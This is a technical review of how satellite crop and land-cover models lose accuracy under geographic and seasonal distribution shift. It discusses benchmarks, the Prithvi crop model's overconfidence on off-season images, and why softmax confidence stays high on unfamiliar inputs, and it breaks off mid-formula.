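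Taori and colleagues tested 204 image classifiers and found that most methods designed to improve robustness did not help under natural shifts. Only training on more diverse data helped with several of these shifts, and even that did not always work. According to *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022), changing only the size of the training set changes accuracy but not effective robustness.

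Fitting the line requires labels from the target region and scores for many models there. Someone with one model and no labels from the region can't fit it, so they can't predict from a high source score how much accuracy the model will lose. At most, the score is a reason to prefer one model over another.

Accuracy in the source region is sometimes a poor guide to accuracy elsewhere. Miller and colleagues trained models to find tumours in tissue images, and models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored between about 50%, which is chance, and 95% on a hospital missing from the training data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy labels combined with irrelevant input features can reverse the relation, so that the models with the best source scores do worst under shift. This could plausibly happen in crop mapping, given the errors in the official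 American crop map.

### What pretraining and special training methods add

Geospatial foundation models learn from images of the whole world, but they still do worse under distribution shift. The broadest check of this so far is *EarthShift* (Doerksen and Kerner, May 2026), the benchmark of paired datasets. It tested eight geospatial foundation models on 11 tasks and five kinds of shift. The models did around 20% worse out of distribution, whatever their architecture, size, pretraining or fine-tuning method. They were about as robust as general-purpose image models, and even models trained from scratch on labelled data.

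No model was consistently the most robust. With full fine-tuning, each of the top three models ranked first on one or two of the five kinds of shift. Good performance on a new sensor is therefore weak evidence that a model will perform well in a new country.

The figure of 20% is an average over all the shifts, so it is not an estimate for a new region. The Prithvi crop model lost nearly 40% of its accuracy between the United States and Europe. *RSPDBench* (2026), a benchmark of image defects, also notes that such shifts usually change several things at once, which makes it hard to say what caused a failure.

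Pretraining may still be worthwhile because it seems to reduce the number of labels needed, but so far there is little sign that it improves transfer in general. *MMEarth-Bench* (Gordon, Belongie and colleagues, 2026) found on five environmental tasks that pretraining tends to help when labelled data are limited. *Are Earth Observation Foundation Models Really Foundation Models?* (Turkoglu and Aasen, 2026) tested pretrained models on crop classification across regions and found inconsistent or marginal gains over the same kind of network trained from random starting values.

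Researchers have also tried changing how models are trained. Ordinary training minimises the average error over all examples. *WILDS* compares it with three alternatives that group examples by where or when they come from. CORAL penalises differences between groups in the averages and correlations of the model's internal features. IRM penalises features that would need different classifiers for different groups, and Group DRO concentrates on the group with the largest error.

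None of the alternatives to ordinary training helped on the satellite tasks. In the worst region of FMoW-WILDS, ordinary training scored 32.3% and the alternatives 30.0% to 31.7%. That experiment grouped images by year, so none of the methods were set up to treat African images separately, and the results are not a fair test of whether they could maintain accuracy in Africa. PovertyMap-WILDS grouped images by country, which is closer to the problem here, and the alternatives still did no better, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.78 against 0.78 for ordinary training.

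Al-Emadi, Yang and Ofli (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Analysing Satellite Imagery Classification under Spatial Domain Shift across Geographic Regions*, using DSGR, a new dataset built to test transfer between world regions. Recent specialised methods all performed weakly, with little difference between them. Ordinary training outperformed the best of them when it started from CLIP, a general model trained to match images with captions.

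*Latent Domain Modeling Improves Robustness to Geographic Shifts* (2025), however, reports that some version of its method had the highest worst-group score on each of four datasets, including both satellite tasks from *WILDS*. Picking the best of several versions after testing somewhat favours the new method. A developer could reasonably try such methods after obtaining a good pretrained model and varied labels, but shouldn't count on them to replace either.

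### The mix of classes in the new region

In *BELDE*, Çağlar and Temizel (2026) trained 17 models on more than a million European satellite images to label each pixel as one of seven land cover types. They tested the models in South Korea and in California and Nevada. All the reference labels came from one global map, WorldCover, so the class definitions were the same in every region, unlike those in the European crop maps used to test Prithvi.

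The best F1 score, averaged over the seven classes, was 83.0% in Europe, 66.4% in California and Nevada, and 58.3% in Korea. Accuracy follows quite a different pattern, as shown by MaxViT, one of the two strongest models.

| Test region | Accuracy (%) | F1 averaged over classes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 88.4 | 82.9 |
| South Korea | 82.5 | 58.2 |
| California and Nevada | 65.7 | 66.4 |

The model's accuracy fell by 6 points in Korea and 23 in the American states, but its F1 score fell by 25 points in Korea and 17 in the American states. Korea therefore looks like the safer place to use the model by accuracy but not by F1.

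Much of this probably comes from the class mix. Accuracy is the share of pixels in each class, π_k, times the share of that class the model gets right, r_k, added up over the classes:

accuracy = Σ π_k × r_k

Trees, which are easy to recognise, cover 35% of the European data and 59% of the Korean data. If a model classified 95% of tree pixels and 60% of all other pixels correctly, its overall accuracy would be 72% with the European share of trees and 81% with the Korean share. A larger share of an easy class can therefore hide a drop in the model's accuracy on individual classes.

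F1 also depends on the class mix, but in the opposite direction for rare classes. Barren land makes up 6% of the European data and 1% of the Korean. Suppose a model finds 80% of barren pixels and wrongly labels 2% of all other pixels barren. In Europe, 72% of the pixels it labels barren would be barren, and its F1 for the class would be 0.76. In Korea, only 29% would be, and F1 would be 0.42, although the model's error rates are the same in both regions. Reporting r_k for every class, along with each class's share of the region, comes closer than either score to isolating what the model has lost.

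The American result may have a similar cause. Nevada has a lot of shrub, but shrub makes up about 1% of the European data and was the hardest class there for all 17 models.

Crop models also miss rare classes over shorter distances. Prithvi and two similar models, SpectralGPT and SatMAE, predicted only the most common crops when they moved from one American state to another. A government that wants the total area of maize might tolerate this, but the map would be useless to someone looking for a minor crop.

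The 17 land-cover models also fit the pattern Miller and colleagues described. Calculated from the published scores, the correlation between a model's F1 in Europe and its F1 in Korea is 0.91, and for California and Nevada it is 0.85. So the European score was a good guide to which model to choose. But choosing well among these models makes up for little of the loss, because the best and worst differed by only 5 points in Europe and 7 in Korea, while every model lost more than 23 points in the move to Korea.

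### Richer embeddings do not always transfer better

AlphaEarth, a foundation model from Google DeepMind, condenses a year of optical, radar, climate and other data into 64 numbers for each 10-metre square of land. Google publishes these embeddings for nearly the whole world, which has let several groups compare them with simpler inputs.

Goyal, Sar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AlphaEarth Embeddings for Crop Classification*, trained crop classifiers on fields in five American counties and tested them in northern India on maize, rice and wheat, the three crops found in both datasets. One set of classifiers used AlphaEarth embeddings, and another used seasonal features, which come from fitting a single yearly wave to the satellite measurements and recording mainly how high it rises and when it peaks.

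Within the United States, AlphaEarth did better. In tests that left out one county at a time, its macro-F1 averaged 0.34, compared with 0.22 to 0.27 for the simpler inputs. These scores are low partly because the tests covered many more crops. The order reversed when models were trained in the United States and tested in India, with 0.326 for AlphaEarth and 0.493 for the seasonal features. For models trained in India and tested in the United States, AlphaEarth scored 0.198 and the seasonal features scored 0.389.

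The AlphaEarth score in India is worse than it looks. Wheat makes up about 83% of the fields in the Indian dataset that grow wheat, maize or rice. If the test kept those proportions, labelling every field as wheat would give a macro-F1 of 0.30.

Goyal and colleagues attribute the difference to what the inputs measure. The timing and size of a crop's seasonal rise depend less on the absolute brightness of the land, which varies with soil and other things. The embeddings contain much more information, some of which describes the American countryside. The farms also differ greatly in size, with average fields of at least 76 hectares in every American county and about a quarter of a hectare in India.

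Transfer can fail over much shorter distances. Ma and colleagues split the American Corn Belt into eastern and western parts, trained random forests on county data from one part, and tested them on the other. They compared AlphaEarth with conventional inputs chosen for each task. For crop yield, the conventional inputs were seasonal curves from satellite images plus monthly temperature and rainfall.

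| Task and measure | Direction | AlphaEarth | Conventional inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maize yield, R² | East to west | 0.02 | 0.66 |
| Maize yield, R² | West to east | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Soybean yield, R² | East to west | −0.28 | 0.53 |
| Soybean yield, R² | West to east | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| Share of land with reduced tillage, R² | East to west | −0.35 | 0.11 |
| Share of land with reduced tillage, R² | West to east | 0.43 | 0.21 |

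In tests that mixed the two parts, models using either kind of input predicted yield with an R² of about 0.75 to 0.80. Those tests held out one state in one year at a time, so the model could train on the same state in other years. A model that could identify a county from its embedding could have reused the county's usual yield, much as the central African biomass model seems to have looked up values from nearby squares. Ma and colleagues did not check this, but it would explain why AlphaEarth did well in the mixed tests but badly on an unfamiliar half of the Corn Belt.

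For yield, models using the conventional inputs lost much less accuracy between regions. One likely reason is that they received rainfall and temperature directly, and a shortage of rain or heat harms a crop in Nebraska much as it does in Ohio. For tillage, which depends more on farmers' decisions, the conventional inputs did poorly in both directions, and AlphaEarth did better from west to east.

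Accuracy also depended heavily on the direction of transfer. Models trained in the west did better in the east than the reverse for both crops and both kinds of input, except for maize with the conventional input. This may be because the western part, which runs from Kansas to North Dakota, covers a wider range of conditions, but the study did not test that explanation. Cover crop mapping showed the opposite pattern. In individual fields, AlphaEarth identified cover crops with 88% accuracy from east to west but only 48% from west to east, below the 50% expected from a coin toss.

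### Where models kept their accuracy

AlphaEarth did well in a study of a very different task. Iqbal, Wongso and Salim (2026), in *Do Satellites See Commuters?*, trained models on 1,925 American counties to estimate how many people commute between each pair of zones, then used them without changes in 325 British districts. Their measure, the common part of commuters, is the overlap between real flows F and predicted flows F̂:

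CPC = 2 Σ min(F, F̂) / (Σ F + Σ F̂)

If 60 people commute on one route and 40 on another, and the model predicts 40 and 60, CPC is 2 × (40 + 40) / 200 = 0.8.

The researchers compared four encoders. RemoteCLIP, which was trained on captioned satellite images, had the highest average score in the United States, at 0.598 against 0.568 for AlphaEarth. In Britain, AlphaEarth scored 0.515 and RemoteCLIP 0.388. SatCLIP, which was trained to match images with their coordinates, did as well as AlphaEarth in Britain.

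AlphaEarth lost only about a tenth of its score. Iqbal and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that radar, elevation and spectral measurements mean the same thing on both sides of the Atlantic, while RemoteCLIP may have learned features of American suburbs and roadside shopping strips. The task probably helped too, because every model also received the population and area of each zone, and commuting flows broadly rise with population and fall with distance in both countries.

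The reversal in Britain qualifies the rule that source accuracy predicts target accuracy. Miller and colleagues, like Çağlar and Temizel, mostly compared models trained on the same images. RemoteCLIP and AlphaEarth, by contrast, learned from different data and give the commuting model different inputs. AlphaEarth and the seasonal crop features differ in the same way, and the input that gave better results at home again gave worse results abroad. A developer can use source scores to choose between architectures that share their inputs, but should be much more careful about using them to choose the inputs.

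The success in Britain did not extend to 14 other urban areas, including Tokyo, Rio de Janeiro and London. No encoder scored above 0.122 on them, while a simple formula based on population and distance scores about 0.32 on comparable American data. London's inclusion suggests that national differences were not the only problem. Its dataset has 932 zones, whereas the training areas had roughly 30 to 200, and the reference data for the 14 areas came from a mix of travel surveys and phone records.

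The British result also depended on how missing data was filled in. The American models were trained to use census data when available and to work with random noise in its place. Britain had no matching census data, and AlphaEarth scored 0.515 when noise was used instead. Filling the gap with zeros, as many programmers would by default, cut the score to 0.249 because the training data never had zeros there.

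Having similar places in the training data can matter more than having many examples from the target region. Oceania, like Africa, had very few training images in FMoW-WILDS, yet models remained most accurate there in the later years. *WILDS* suggests that Oceania's buildings and roads resemble those of regions with plenty of data. This is a hypothesis, but it agrees with Taori and colleagues' finding that diverse data helps where more data alone often doesn't.

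This is more useful to a user than a general rule about distance. Soybean models based on AlphaEarth failed between the neighbouring eastern and western Corn Belt, while the commuting model mostly worked between American counties and Britain, an ocean apart. Before looking at any scores, the user can ask whether the inputs measure something that determines the answer in both places, whether the common classes are the same, and whether the training data include places like the target. In the African maize study, the answer to the first question was probably no, because nothing in the inputs recorded seed, fertiliser or soil fertility.

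### Comparing published losses

A model's accuracy loss is the difference between its score in the region where it was trained and its score in a new region, so it depends on how researchers test the model in both. Çağlar and Temizel split their European images at random, which probably raised the 83% score in Europe and made the losses in Korea and America look larger.

Whether training and test images could overlap also affected the result for PovertyMap-WILDS. The WILDS paper reports a much larger loss of accuracy between countries than the earlier study that supplied the data. It attributes the difference to the earlier study keeping its training and test images from overlapping, whereas WILDS allowed overlap within the training countries, which let the model benefit from memorising places.

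Corley, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) warn in *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* that papers report conflicting scores for the same model on the same benchmark. In the commuting study, for example, Iqbal and colleagues got a CPC of 0.602 when they reran the original RemoteCLIP system on the American counties under the same conditions, while its creators had reported 0.623. That difference of 0.021 is two-thirds of the gap Iqbal and colleagues found between RemoteCLIP and AlphaEarth in their American results.

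Differences of a few points between papers are therefore a poor basis for choosing a model. A developer comparing two models should test both on the same held-out regions, with the same labels and metric. Discrepancies between papers are far too small to explain losses as large as those in Africa or Korea.

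## A crop-mapping model that stayed confident when it was wrong

Most of the studies described so far didn't record how confident their models were, so they can't show whether a user without labels would have noticed the loss of accuracy. Kolluru and colleagues recorded confidence at some of their 37 sites. They ran the Prithvi crop model as released, the way most users would, and then changed one condition at a time to see what made it fail.

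### What the model received and how the study scored it

The model uses three six-band images to assign each pixel to one of 13 classes: maize, soybeans, winter wheat, alfalfa, cotton, sorghum, fallow land, natural vegetation, forest, wetlands, open water, developed or barren land, and "other". The encoder can also use an image's date and location, but the study supplied neither, following the developers' setup for the released crop model. If a user gives it three winter images, the model can therefore infer the season only from how the fields look.

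According to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Multi-Temporal Crop Classification*, the developers narrowed the roughly 5,000 American samples to 3,854 by discarding patches of land with cloud or missing data. They reserved a fifth of the remaining patches for validation. Each patch has an early, a middle and a late image from between March and September 2022, so every example shows its crops through the same American growing season.

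The training labels came from the Cropland Data Layer, the official American crop map, and the study scored the American sites against later editions of the same map. This favours the model on those sites, because reproducing the map's patterns, including its mistakes, counts as correct. The training patches also came from across the contiguous United States, so some probably lie near or inside the twelve American sites.

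Elsewhere, the researchers used Canada's annual crop inventory, the MapBiomas land-cover maps for South America, and EUCROPMAP for Europe. They translated each map's classes into the model's 13 and left out pixels whose class had no counterpart. The translation is rough. In the Joint Research Center's class list for EUCROPMAP, for example, alfalfa has no class of its own, and orchards and other permanent crops count as woodland.

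### Accuracy in four areas

Mean accuracy was 0.646 at the twelve sites in the United States, 0.552 at seven in South America, 0.457 at nine in Canada and 0.402 at nine in Europe. Kolluru and colleagues describe these areas as increasingly distant from the training data, but they did not measure that distance, and their order puts South America closer to the American Midwest than Canada is. Accuracy also varied widely within each area. It was 0.844 at Kearney in Nebraska and 0.24 at Ravenna in Italy, while Santa Maria in Brazil, at 0.690, did better than seven of the American sites.

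The areas rank differently by macro-F1, which was 0.336 in the United States, 0.245 in Europe, 0.188 in South America and 0.162 in Canada. Classes are more evenly mixed in the European scenes than in the Canadian ones, so the model can gain less accuracy there from a few dominant classes. Even the American score is low, so the model was already weak on minor classes in the region where it was trained.

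The European figure probably understates the model's performance. *Identifying hotspots of greenhouse gas emissions from drained peatlands*, which used the 2022 European crop map, gives the map's accuracy as 71% over 19 crops, so some of the model's apparent errors must be errors in the map. Some sites may also have been scored against a map from the wrong year. Kolluru and colleagues write that they used a map of the same year for every site, but their images of Ravenna and of Oise in France date from 2023, and the Joint Research Center lists European maps only for 2018 and 2022. If they used the 2022 map, many fields will have had a different crop by 2023, because farmers rotate crops. Without these two sites, which are among the three worst in Europe, the European average would be about 0.44, close to Canada's.

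### The same fields in and out of season

The researchers built matched pairs to separate the effect of timing from that of place. Each pair has two sets of three images of the same site, scored against the same reference map for the same year. One set was taken during the local growing season and the other outside it. Only eight sites had suitable images for both sets: four in the United States, two in Europe, one in Canada and one in Brazil.

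Besides accuracy, confidence and ECE, they calculated entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the classes:

H = −Σ p_k ln p_k

Here p_k is the probability of class k. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and 2.56 when all 13 classes are equally likely. The researchers ran the model 20 times with Monte Carlo dropout, which switched off about a tenth of the units in the model's last part on each run. They then averaged the probabilities from those runs and calculated the entropy of the average.

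| Site | Accuracy, in → off season | Mean confidence | ECE | Dropout entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kearney, Nebraska | 0.844 → 0.359 | 0.846 → 0.760 | 0.004 → 0.401 | 0.484 → 0.763 |
| Urbana, Illinois | 0.761 → 0.102 | 0.779 → 0.565 | 0.027 → 0.463 | 0.676 → 1.239 |
| Wichita Falls, Texas | 0.688 → 0.559 | 0.658 → 0.635 | 0.030 → 0.076 | 1.052 → 1.119 |
| Giurgiu, Romania | 0.430 → 0.187 | 0.616 → 0.610 | 0.187 → 0.423 | 1.104 → 1.165 |
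| Thizy, France | 0.562 → 0.532 | 0.589 → 0.560 | 0.032 → 0.028 | 1.142 → 1.315 |

Over all eight pairs, mean accuracy fell from 0.63 to 0.36, while mean confidence fell only from 0.68 to 0.61. The worst case was Urbana, where the model got 10% of pixels right with a mean confidence of 0.57. Thizy lost very little accuracy, and its off-season images were among the closest to the growing season.

At Kearney, Urbana and Giurgiu, the off-season ECE equals mean confidence minus accuracy. This happens only when confidence exceeds accuracy in practically every bin, so the model was overconfident at both high and low confidence. Discarding the low-confidence pixels would have left a smaller map on which the model was still overconfident.

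The study also mapped confident errors, which are wrong pixels with a confidence of at least 0.50. Off season, they covered from 12% of the scene at Thizy to 51% at Kearney and Urbana. At Kearney, only about 16% of pixels were wrong in season at any confidence level, so the share of confident errors at least tripled off season. At Thizy, 44% of pixels were already wrong in season, so the 12% may not be an increase.

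Many of these errors came from a few classes that the model assigned too widely. At Kearney, the share of the scene labelled "other" grew from under 1% to 39%. Those labels had a mean confidence of 0.77, and almost none were correct. At Urbana, the model labelled 28% of the scene fallow, with a precision of zero, and 34% natural vegetation. These errors are understandable, because outside the growing season a maize field is often bare soil or stubble, much like fallow land, and none of the 13 classes means "between crops".

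This also explains why performance dropped mainly for crops. Off-season images don't show the seasonal changes that distinguish one crop from another, whereas a lake or a forest is recognisable on a single date. Off season, F1 scores for the crop classes fell to between 12% and 19% of their in-season values, while those for land-cover classes such as water and natural vegetation fell to between 66% and 93%.

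### Confidence when the season was right

The in-season results are more relevant to someone moving a model to a new region, and they are more reassuring than the study's emphasis on silent failure suggests. Confidence was within 0.06 of accuracy at six of the eight sites, including Thizy, Santa Maria and Rainy River in Ontario, which are all outside the country that supplied the labels. The correlation between confidence and accuracy across the eight sites was about 0.9, compared with about 0.2 off season, so ranking the in-season maps by confidence would have put them roughly in order of accuracy.

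The two exceptions were Dimmitt in Texas, where confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.11, and Giurgiu, where the gap was 0.19. Dimmitt shows that overconfidence can occur in the United States too, but Giurgiu is more worrying for a foreign user. Its in-season confidence was 0.62, close to the 0.66 at Wichita Falls, but its accuracy was 0.43, compared with 0.69. Anyone looking only at confidence would have expected the two maps to be of similar quality.

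Eight sites are too few to say how often a new region behaves like Giurgiu rather than Thizy. Only two of the eight are European, and neither is among the places where the model did worst, such as Ravenna or the site near Seville.

### Whether entropy gave a better warning

Kolluru and colleagues conclude that confidence did not flag the loss of accuracy at seven of the eight pairs, while dropout entropy flagged it at all eight. They recommend using entropy or an ensemble instead of confidence wherever the timing of the images may be wrong.

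Their table doesn't support such a sharp contrast, because they judged the two signals by different criteria. They counted entropy as a warning if it rose at all, but counted confidence as a failure if ECE rose, which depends on how far accuracy fell as well as on how confidence changed. If any change in the right direction is enough, confidence also gave a warning, since mean confidence was lower off season in all eight pairs. Both signals moved least at Giurgiu, where confidence fell by 0.006 and entropy rose by 0.061.

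The size of the changes doesn't show that entropy was a better guide than confidence either. Across the eight pairs, the loss of accuracy correlates at 0.74 with the rise in entropy and at 0.81 with the fall in confidence, but eight pairs are too few for that difference to mean anything. Entropy rose nearly three times as much at Thizy as at Giurgiu, although accuracy fell by 3 points at Thizy and by 24 at Giurgiu.

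A user in a new region usually has one run and no matched run to compare it with, so the absolute value matters more than the change. Off-season entropy at Kearney was 0.763, lower than in-season entropy at six of the other seven sites, including Wichita Falls at 1.052. Any fixed entropy threshold that flagged the bad Kearney map would also have rejected those six properly timed maps, and the same is true of confidence. Dimmitt's was the most uncertain in-season map by either measure. A threshold set just beyond its value would have flagged three of the eight off-season maps using confidence and two using entropy, but would have missed Kearney and Giurgiu with either measure.

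The two signals probably behaved alike because of what this kind of entropy measures. Gonzalez-Calabuig, Cohrs and colleagues (2025), in *SHRUG-FM*, a method for deciding when to withhold a satellite model's predictions, split the entropy of an averaged prediction into two parts:

H(p̄) = I + (1/N) Σ H(p_i)

Here p_i is the set of probabilities from run i, p̄ is their average over N runs, and I is the mutual information, which measures how much the runs disagree. Only I represents epistemic uncertainty. The other term, the average entropy of the separate runs, can be high even when all the runs agree exactly.

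Kolluru and colleagues report the total entropy, H(p̄). Their dropout runs chose the same class as the ordinary run without dropout on 98.2% to 99.6% of pixels, so the mutual information, I, was probably small, and the ordinary run alone would probably have shown most of the rise in entropy. The entropy of a single run can still carry information that confidence leaves out. If a pixel has a probability of 0.60 for one class and 0.40 for another, its entropy is 0.67. If the 0.40 is spread evenly over four classes, entropy rises to 1.23 but confidence is still 0.60.

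The dropout runs agreed so closely at least partly because the released model has dropout only in its last part. The encoder produces the same embedding every time, so if that embedding misrepresents an unfamiliar landscape, all 20 runs share the error. This is why the researchers call their entropy a lower bound on the model's epistemic uncertainty. Training several last parts separately doesn't solve this problem, because they still share an encoder. When Lehmann and colleagues put five separately trained classifiers on a fixed Prithvi encoder, ECE fell by 0.026 under moderate simulated cloud but rose by 0.027 under the heaviest. The Prithvi crop study therefore doesn't show whether an ensemble of complete models would have given a clearer warning.

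### How much of the loss abroad comes from timing

The matched pairs show that badly timed images can do as much damage as a change of continent. Kolluru and colleagues also attribute much of the decline between continents to bad timing, but their data give little support for this in Europe. The 37-site comparison uses the in-season scores for Giurgiu and Thizy, so the images of both sites were already well timed by the study's own standard. The European images also generally have similar dates to the American ones. Those of Giurgiu are from 5 April, 14 July and 17 October, and those of Urbana are from 30 March, 13 July and 6 October. Even with well-timed images at both sites, accuracy was 0.43 at Giurgiu and 0.76 at Urbana.

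Smaller mismatches in timing may still matter. The first image of the site near Seville dates from mid-April, which may be too late in such a warm place to show the winter crops greening up. Timing is also a more plausible explanation for South America, where the images of Porto Alegre run from February to August, into the southern winter. Two Brazilian sites in the study, one with well-timed images and one with badly timed images, show the same contrast as the matched pairs. But the two sites differ in more than their image dates, and nobody has re-run the whole comparison with the best dates for each place.

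### Choosing better dates

At all eight paired sites, a user could have told without labels that the off-season set was wrong by comparing the image dates with a local crop calendar, regardless of the model's confidence. The failure was silent only for users who checked the model's output but not its input, and replacing the off-season images fixes it without retraining.

Accuracy also depended on the spacing of the images. Kolluru and colleagues varied the middle date and the gap between consecutive images at 20 sites. Within the growing season, mean accuracy rose from 0.489 with 15-day gaps to 0.597 with 75-day gaps, and changed little between 45 and 90 days. Images taken two weeks apart show nearly the same stage of growth. Accuracy was highest with 75-day gaps at maize and soybean sites, and with 90-day gaps at wheat and mixed sites. Gaps of 75 days spread the three images over about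 five months. The paper's practical guidance at one point gives 45 to 90 days as the span of the whole set, which doesn't match the experiment. Wide gaps limit how early in the year a user can have a good map, because the user has to wait for the last image.

Calendar dates are only a rough guide to growth, since crops develop faster in warm places and warm years. Nyborg, Pelletier and Assent (2022), in *Generalized Classification of Satellite Image Time Series with Thermal Positional Encoding*, had already blamed poor transfer between European regions mainly on shifts of the growing season. Their remedy was to give the model the warmth accumulated by each image date in place of the day of the year. Turkoglu, Ledain and colleagues (2025), in *T3S*, used the same quantity to choose the images. Each day contributes

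GDD = max(0, (T_max + T_min)/2 − T_base)

growing degree days, where T_max and T_min are the day's highest and lowest temperatures and T_base is the temperature below which crops barely grow, here 0°C. A day between 10 and 20 degrees adds 15. The method adds these up over the season, divides the total into 24 equal steps, and takes the least cloudy image from each step.

Turkoglu and colleagues trained a crop model on Swiss fields in 2021, a cool year, and tested it on 2022, an unusually warm one. With images evenly spaced by calendar, accuracy was 70.1% and ECE was 5.3%. Choosing images by warmth instead raised accuracy to 76.0% and lowered ECE to 0.4%. Part of the accuracy gain came from avoiding clouds, since taking the least cloudy image from each calendar interval gave 73.8%. That method still had an ECE of 4.4%, so most of the improvement in calibration came from aligning the images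 with growth. When the model was trained on 2022 and tested on 2021, choosing by warmth was only half a point more accurate than choosing by cloud. Nyborg's version, which changes how the model encodes time rather than which images it uses, reduced accuracy from 72.1% to 63.9% in the transfer between 2022 and 2023.

These results support aligning dates, but Turkoglu and colleagues trained their models on images chosen by warmth. The results don't show whether choosing images this way would help a model already trained on calendar dates. The Prithvi study tests that only crudely, by comparing images from the right season with images from the wrong one.

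Other input faults can be detected without labels. Kolluru and colleagues added artificial cloud at 14 sites and found the model dependable when cloud covered less than 15% of the scene and unreliable above 25%. Cloud in one image did much less harm than cloud in all three. They also removed each band in turn, replacing it with either its average value or zeros. With averages, losing the red band did the most damage. Zeros were worse than averages for every band, as they were for the missing census data in the British commuting study.

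### A larger encoder and a shorter list of classes

The researchers also ran the previous Prithvi crop model, which has 100 million parameters instead of 600 million, on the same images. The newer model was more accurate in all four areas, by 0.055 in the United States, 0.068 in South America, 0.041 in Canada and 0.105 in Europe. The researchers write that the advantage grows with distance from the training data, though Canada, with the smallest gain, doesn't fit that pattern. *Prithvi-EO-2.0* (2024), the encoder's own paper, reports that the upgrade raised accuracy averaged over classes from 60.7% to 68.8% on an American crop benchmark, so the improvement in the United States carried over to other regions. But the newer model's errors were no easier to spot. In the off-season images of Kearney, its mean confidence in the "other" class was 0.77, compared with 0.46 for the older model.

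The second fix that required no retraining was to merge the classes the model confused most often: forest with wetlands, alfalfa with fallow land, and sorghum with "other". This reduced the 13 classes to 10 and raised accuracy by 8.4 percentage points on average.

Accuracy could not have fallen. If n_ij is the number of pixels of class i that the model labelled j, and N is the number of all pixels, merging i and j changes accuracy by

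(n_ij + n_ji) / N

which is never negative. The merge turns those errors into correct answers by no longer asking for the distinction. The researchers acknowledge this and point to macro-F1, which rose from 0.244 to 0.313, as a sign that the gain is real. But macro-F1 is an average over classes, and merging removes the weakest ones from the list. If three of 13 classes had scored zero and simply dropped out of the average, 0.244 would have become 0.317 without a single pixel changing. Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance, is a stricter check, and it rose from 0.331 to 0.394. The researchers also picked the merges from the errors at these same 37 sites, so the gain at a new site could well be smaller.

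The merge is more informative as a diagnosis. The table shows mean accuracy for both models and for the shorter list, calculated from the published averages and differences.

| Area | Older model, 13 classes | Newer model, 13 classes | Newer model, 10 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.591 | 0.646 | 0.666 |
| South America | 0.484 | 0.552 | 0.663 |
| Canada | 0.416 | 0.457 | 0.649 |
| Europe | 0.297 | 0.402 | 0.442 |

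With ten classes, Canada and South America come within two points of the United States, and only Europe remains far behind. Most of the shortfall in Canada and South America therefore came from three pairs of classes. Moncton in New Brunswick, for example, gained 42 points. Real differences in farming, mismatched class lists and errors in the reference map may all contribute to Europe's remaining shortfall.

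How much the shorter list helps depends on what the map is for. It makes no difference to someone estimating the area of maize, because none of the merges involves maize. But anyone who needs to know where farmers grow alfalfa can't use a class that combines it with idle land.

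## Why confidence can stay high when accuracy falls

Kolluru and colleagues say the Prithvi crop model makes confident errors because it calculates confidence from one set of class probabilities, which cannot show whether an input resembles the training data. This explains why confidence can stay high in a new region, but not why the model was well calibrated at Thizy in France and 0.19 too confident at Giurgiu in Romania, when both sites had well-timed images. That difference depends on how an unfamiliar image changes the numbers inside a network, and two results on this question seem at first to contradict each other.

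### Softmax compares only the classes it knows

The last layer of a classifier gives each class k a score z_k, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j)

Suppose a model can classify fields only as maize, soybeans or wheat, and it gives a maize field scores of 6, 3 and 1. Softmax converts these scores into a confidence of 0.95 in maize. A field of sugar cane matches none of the three classes well and gets −4, −7 and −9. Every score is ten lower, but softmax uses only the differences between scores, which are the same, so the confidence in maize is again 0.95.

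The probabilities must add up to one over the listed classes, so they cannot indicate "none of these". Including an "other" class only partly solves this. The Prithvi crop model, for example, learned its "other" class from particular kinds of American land, and an unfamiliar field may not resemble any of them.

Training does not correct a model's overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs. The usual training loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct class. This loss keeps falling as the correct class's score rises further above the others, even on examples the model already classifies correctly. The training data also contains no examples for which all of the model's classes are wrong.

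### Far from the data, a ReLU network becomes certain

Softmax can give high confidence on unfamiliar inputs. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a large family of networks always does so when the input is extreme enough.

These networks alternate weighted sums with a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. As long as the same internal units stay above zero, the whole network is a linear formula, z = Vx + a, where x is the input and V and a are fixed numbers. When a unit crosses zero, V and a change. The network therefore divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, with one linear formula in each.

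Now multiply an input x by a growing number α, which moves it along a straight line away from the origin. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one never comes back to it. Since there are finitely many, the line must at some point enter a region and stay there. From then on, the difference between the scores of classes k and j is

z_k − z_j = α (V_k − V_j)·x + (a_k − a_j)

where V_k is the row of V that belongs to class k. Unless two classes have identical rows, in almost every direction the score of one class grows faster than all the others. Its lead increases without limit, and its softmax probability tends to 1.

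For example, suppose two classes, k and j, have (V_k − V_j)·x = 0.5 and a_k − a_j = −1. At α = 2 the scores are equal, so confidence in class k is 0.50. It rises to 0.88 at α = 6 and 0.99 at α = 12, although nothing about the input has made class k more plausible.

High confidence far from the training data results from this design, and other classifiers can behave differently. Hein and colleagues also showed that a radial basis function network, which scores an input by its closeness to training examples, gives all classes nearly equal probabilities far from those examples, because all the scores fade to zero. For ordinary networks, they proposed adding noise images to the training data and penalising confident answers on them. This lowered confidence on noise and on unrelated sets of real images.

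The theorem has little bearing on a new region, because it concerns inputs that can grow without limit. Pixel values have a maximum, as Hein and colleagues point out, and brightness does not differ a thousandfold between fields in Nebraska and Romania. The proof also doesn't cover transformers such as Prithvi's encoder, whose attention layers multiply parts of the input together and so are not piecewise linear. The theorem is more relevant to faulty inputs. Satellite archives often store reflectance as whole numbers up to 10,000, and if a user forgets to convert them to fractions, every input is 10,000 times too large.

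### Why confidence sometimes falls by itself

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found nearly the opposite. As inputs became less like the training data, the outputs of their networks drifted towards a constant, which was close to the best guess a model could make without looking at the input at all:

f* = argmin over f of (1/N) Σ L(f, y_i)

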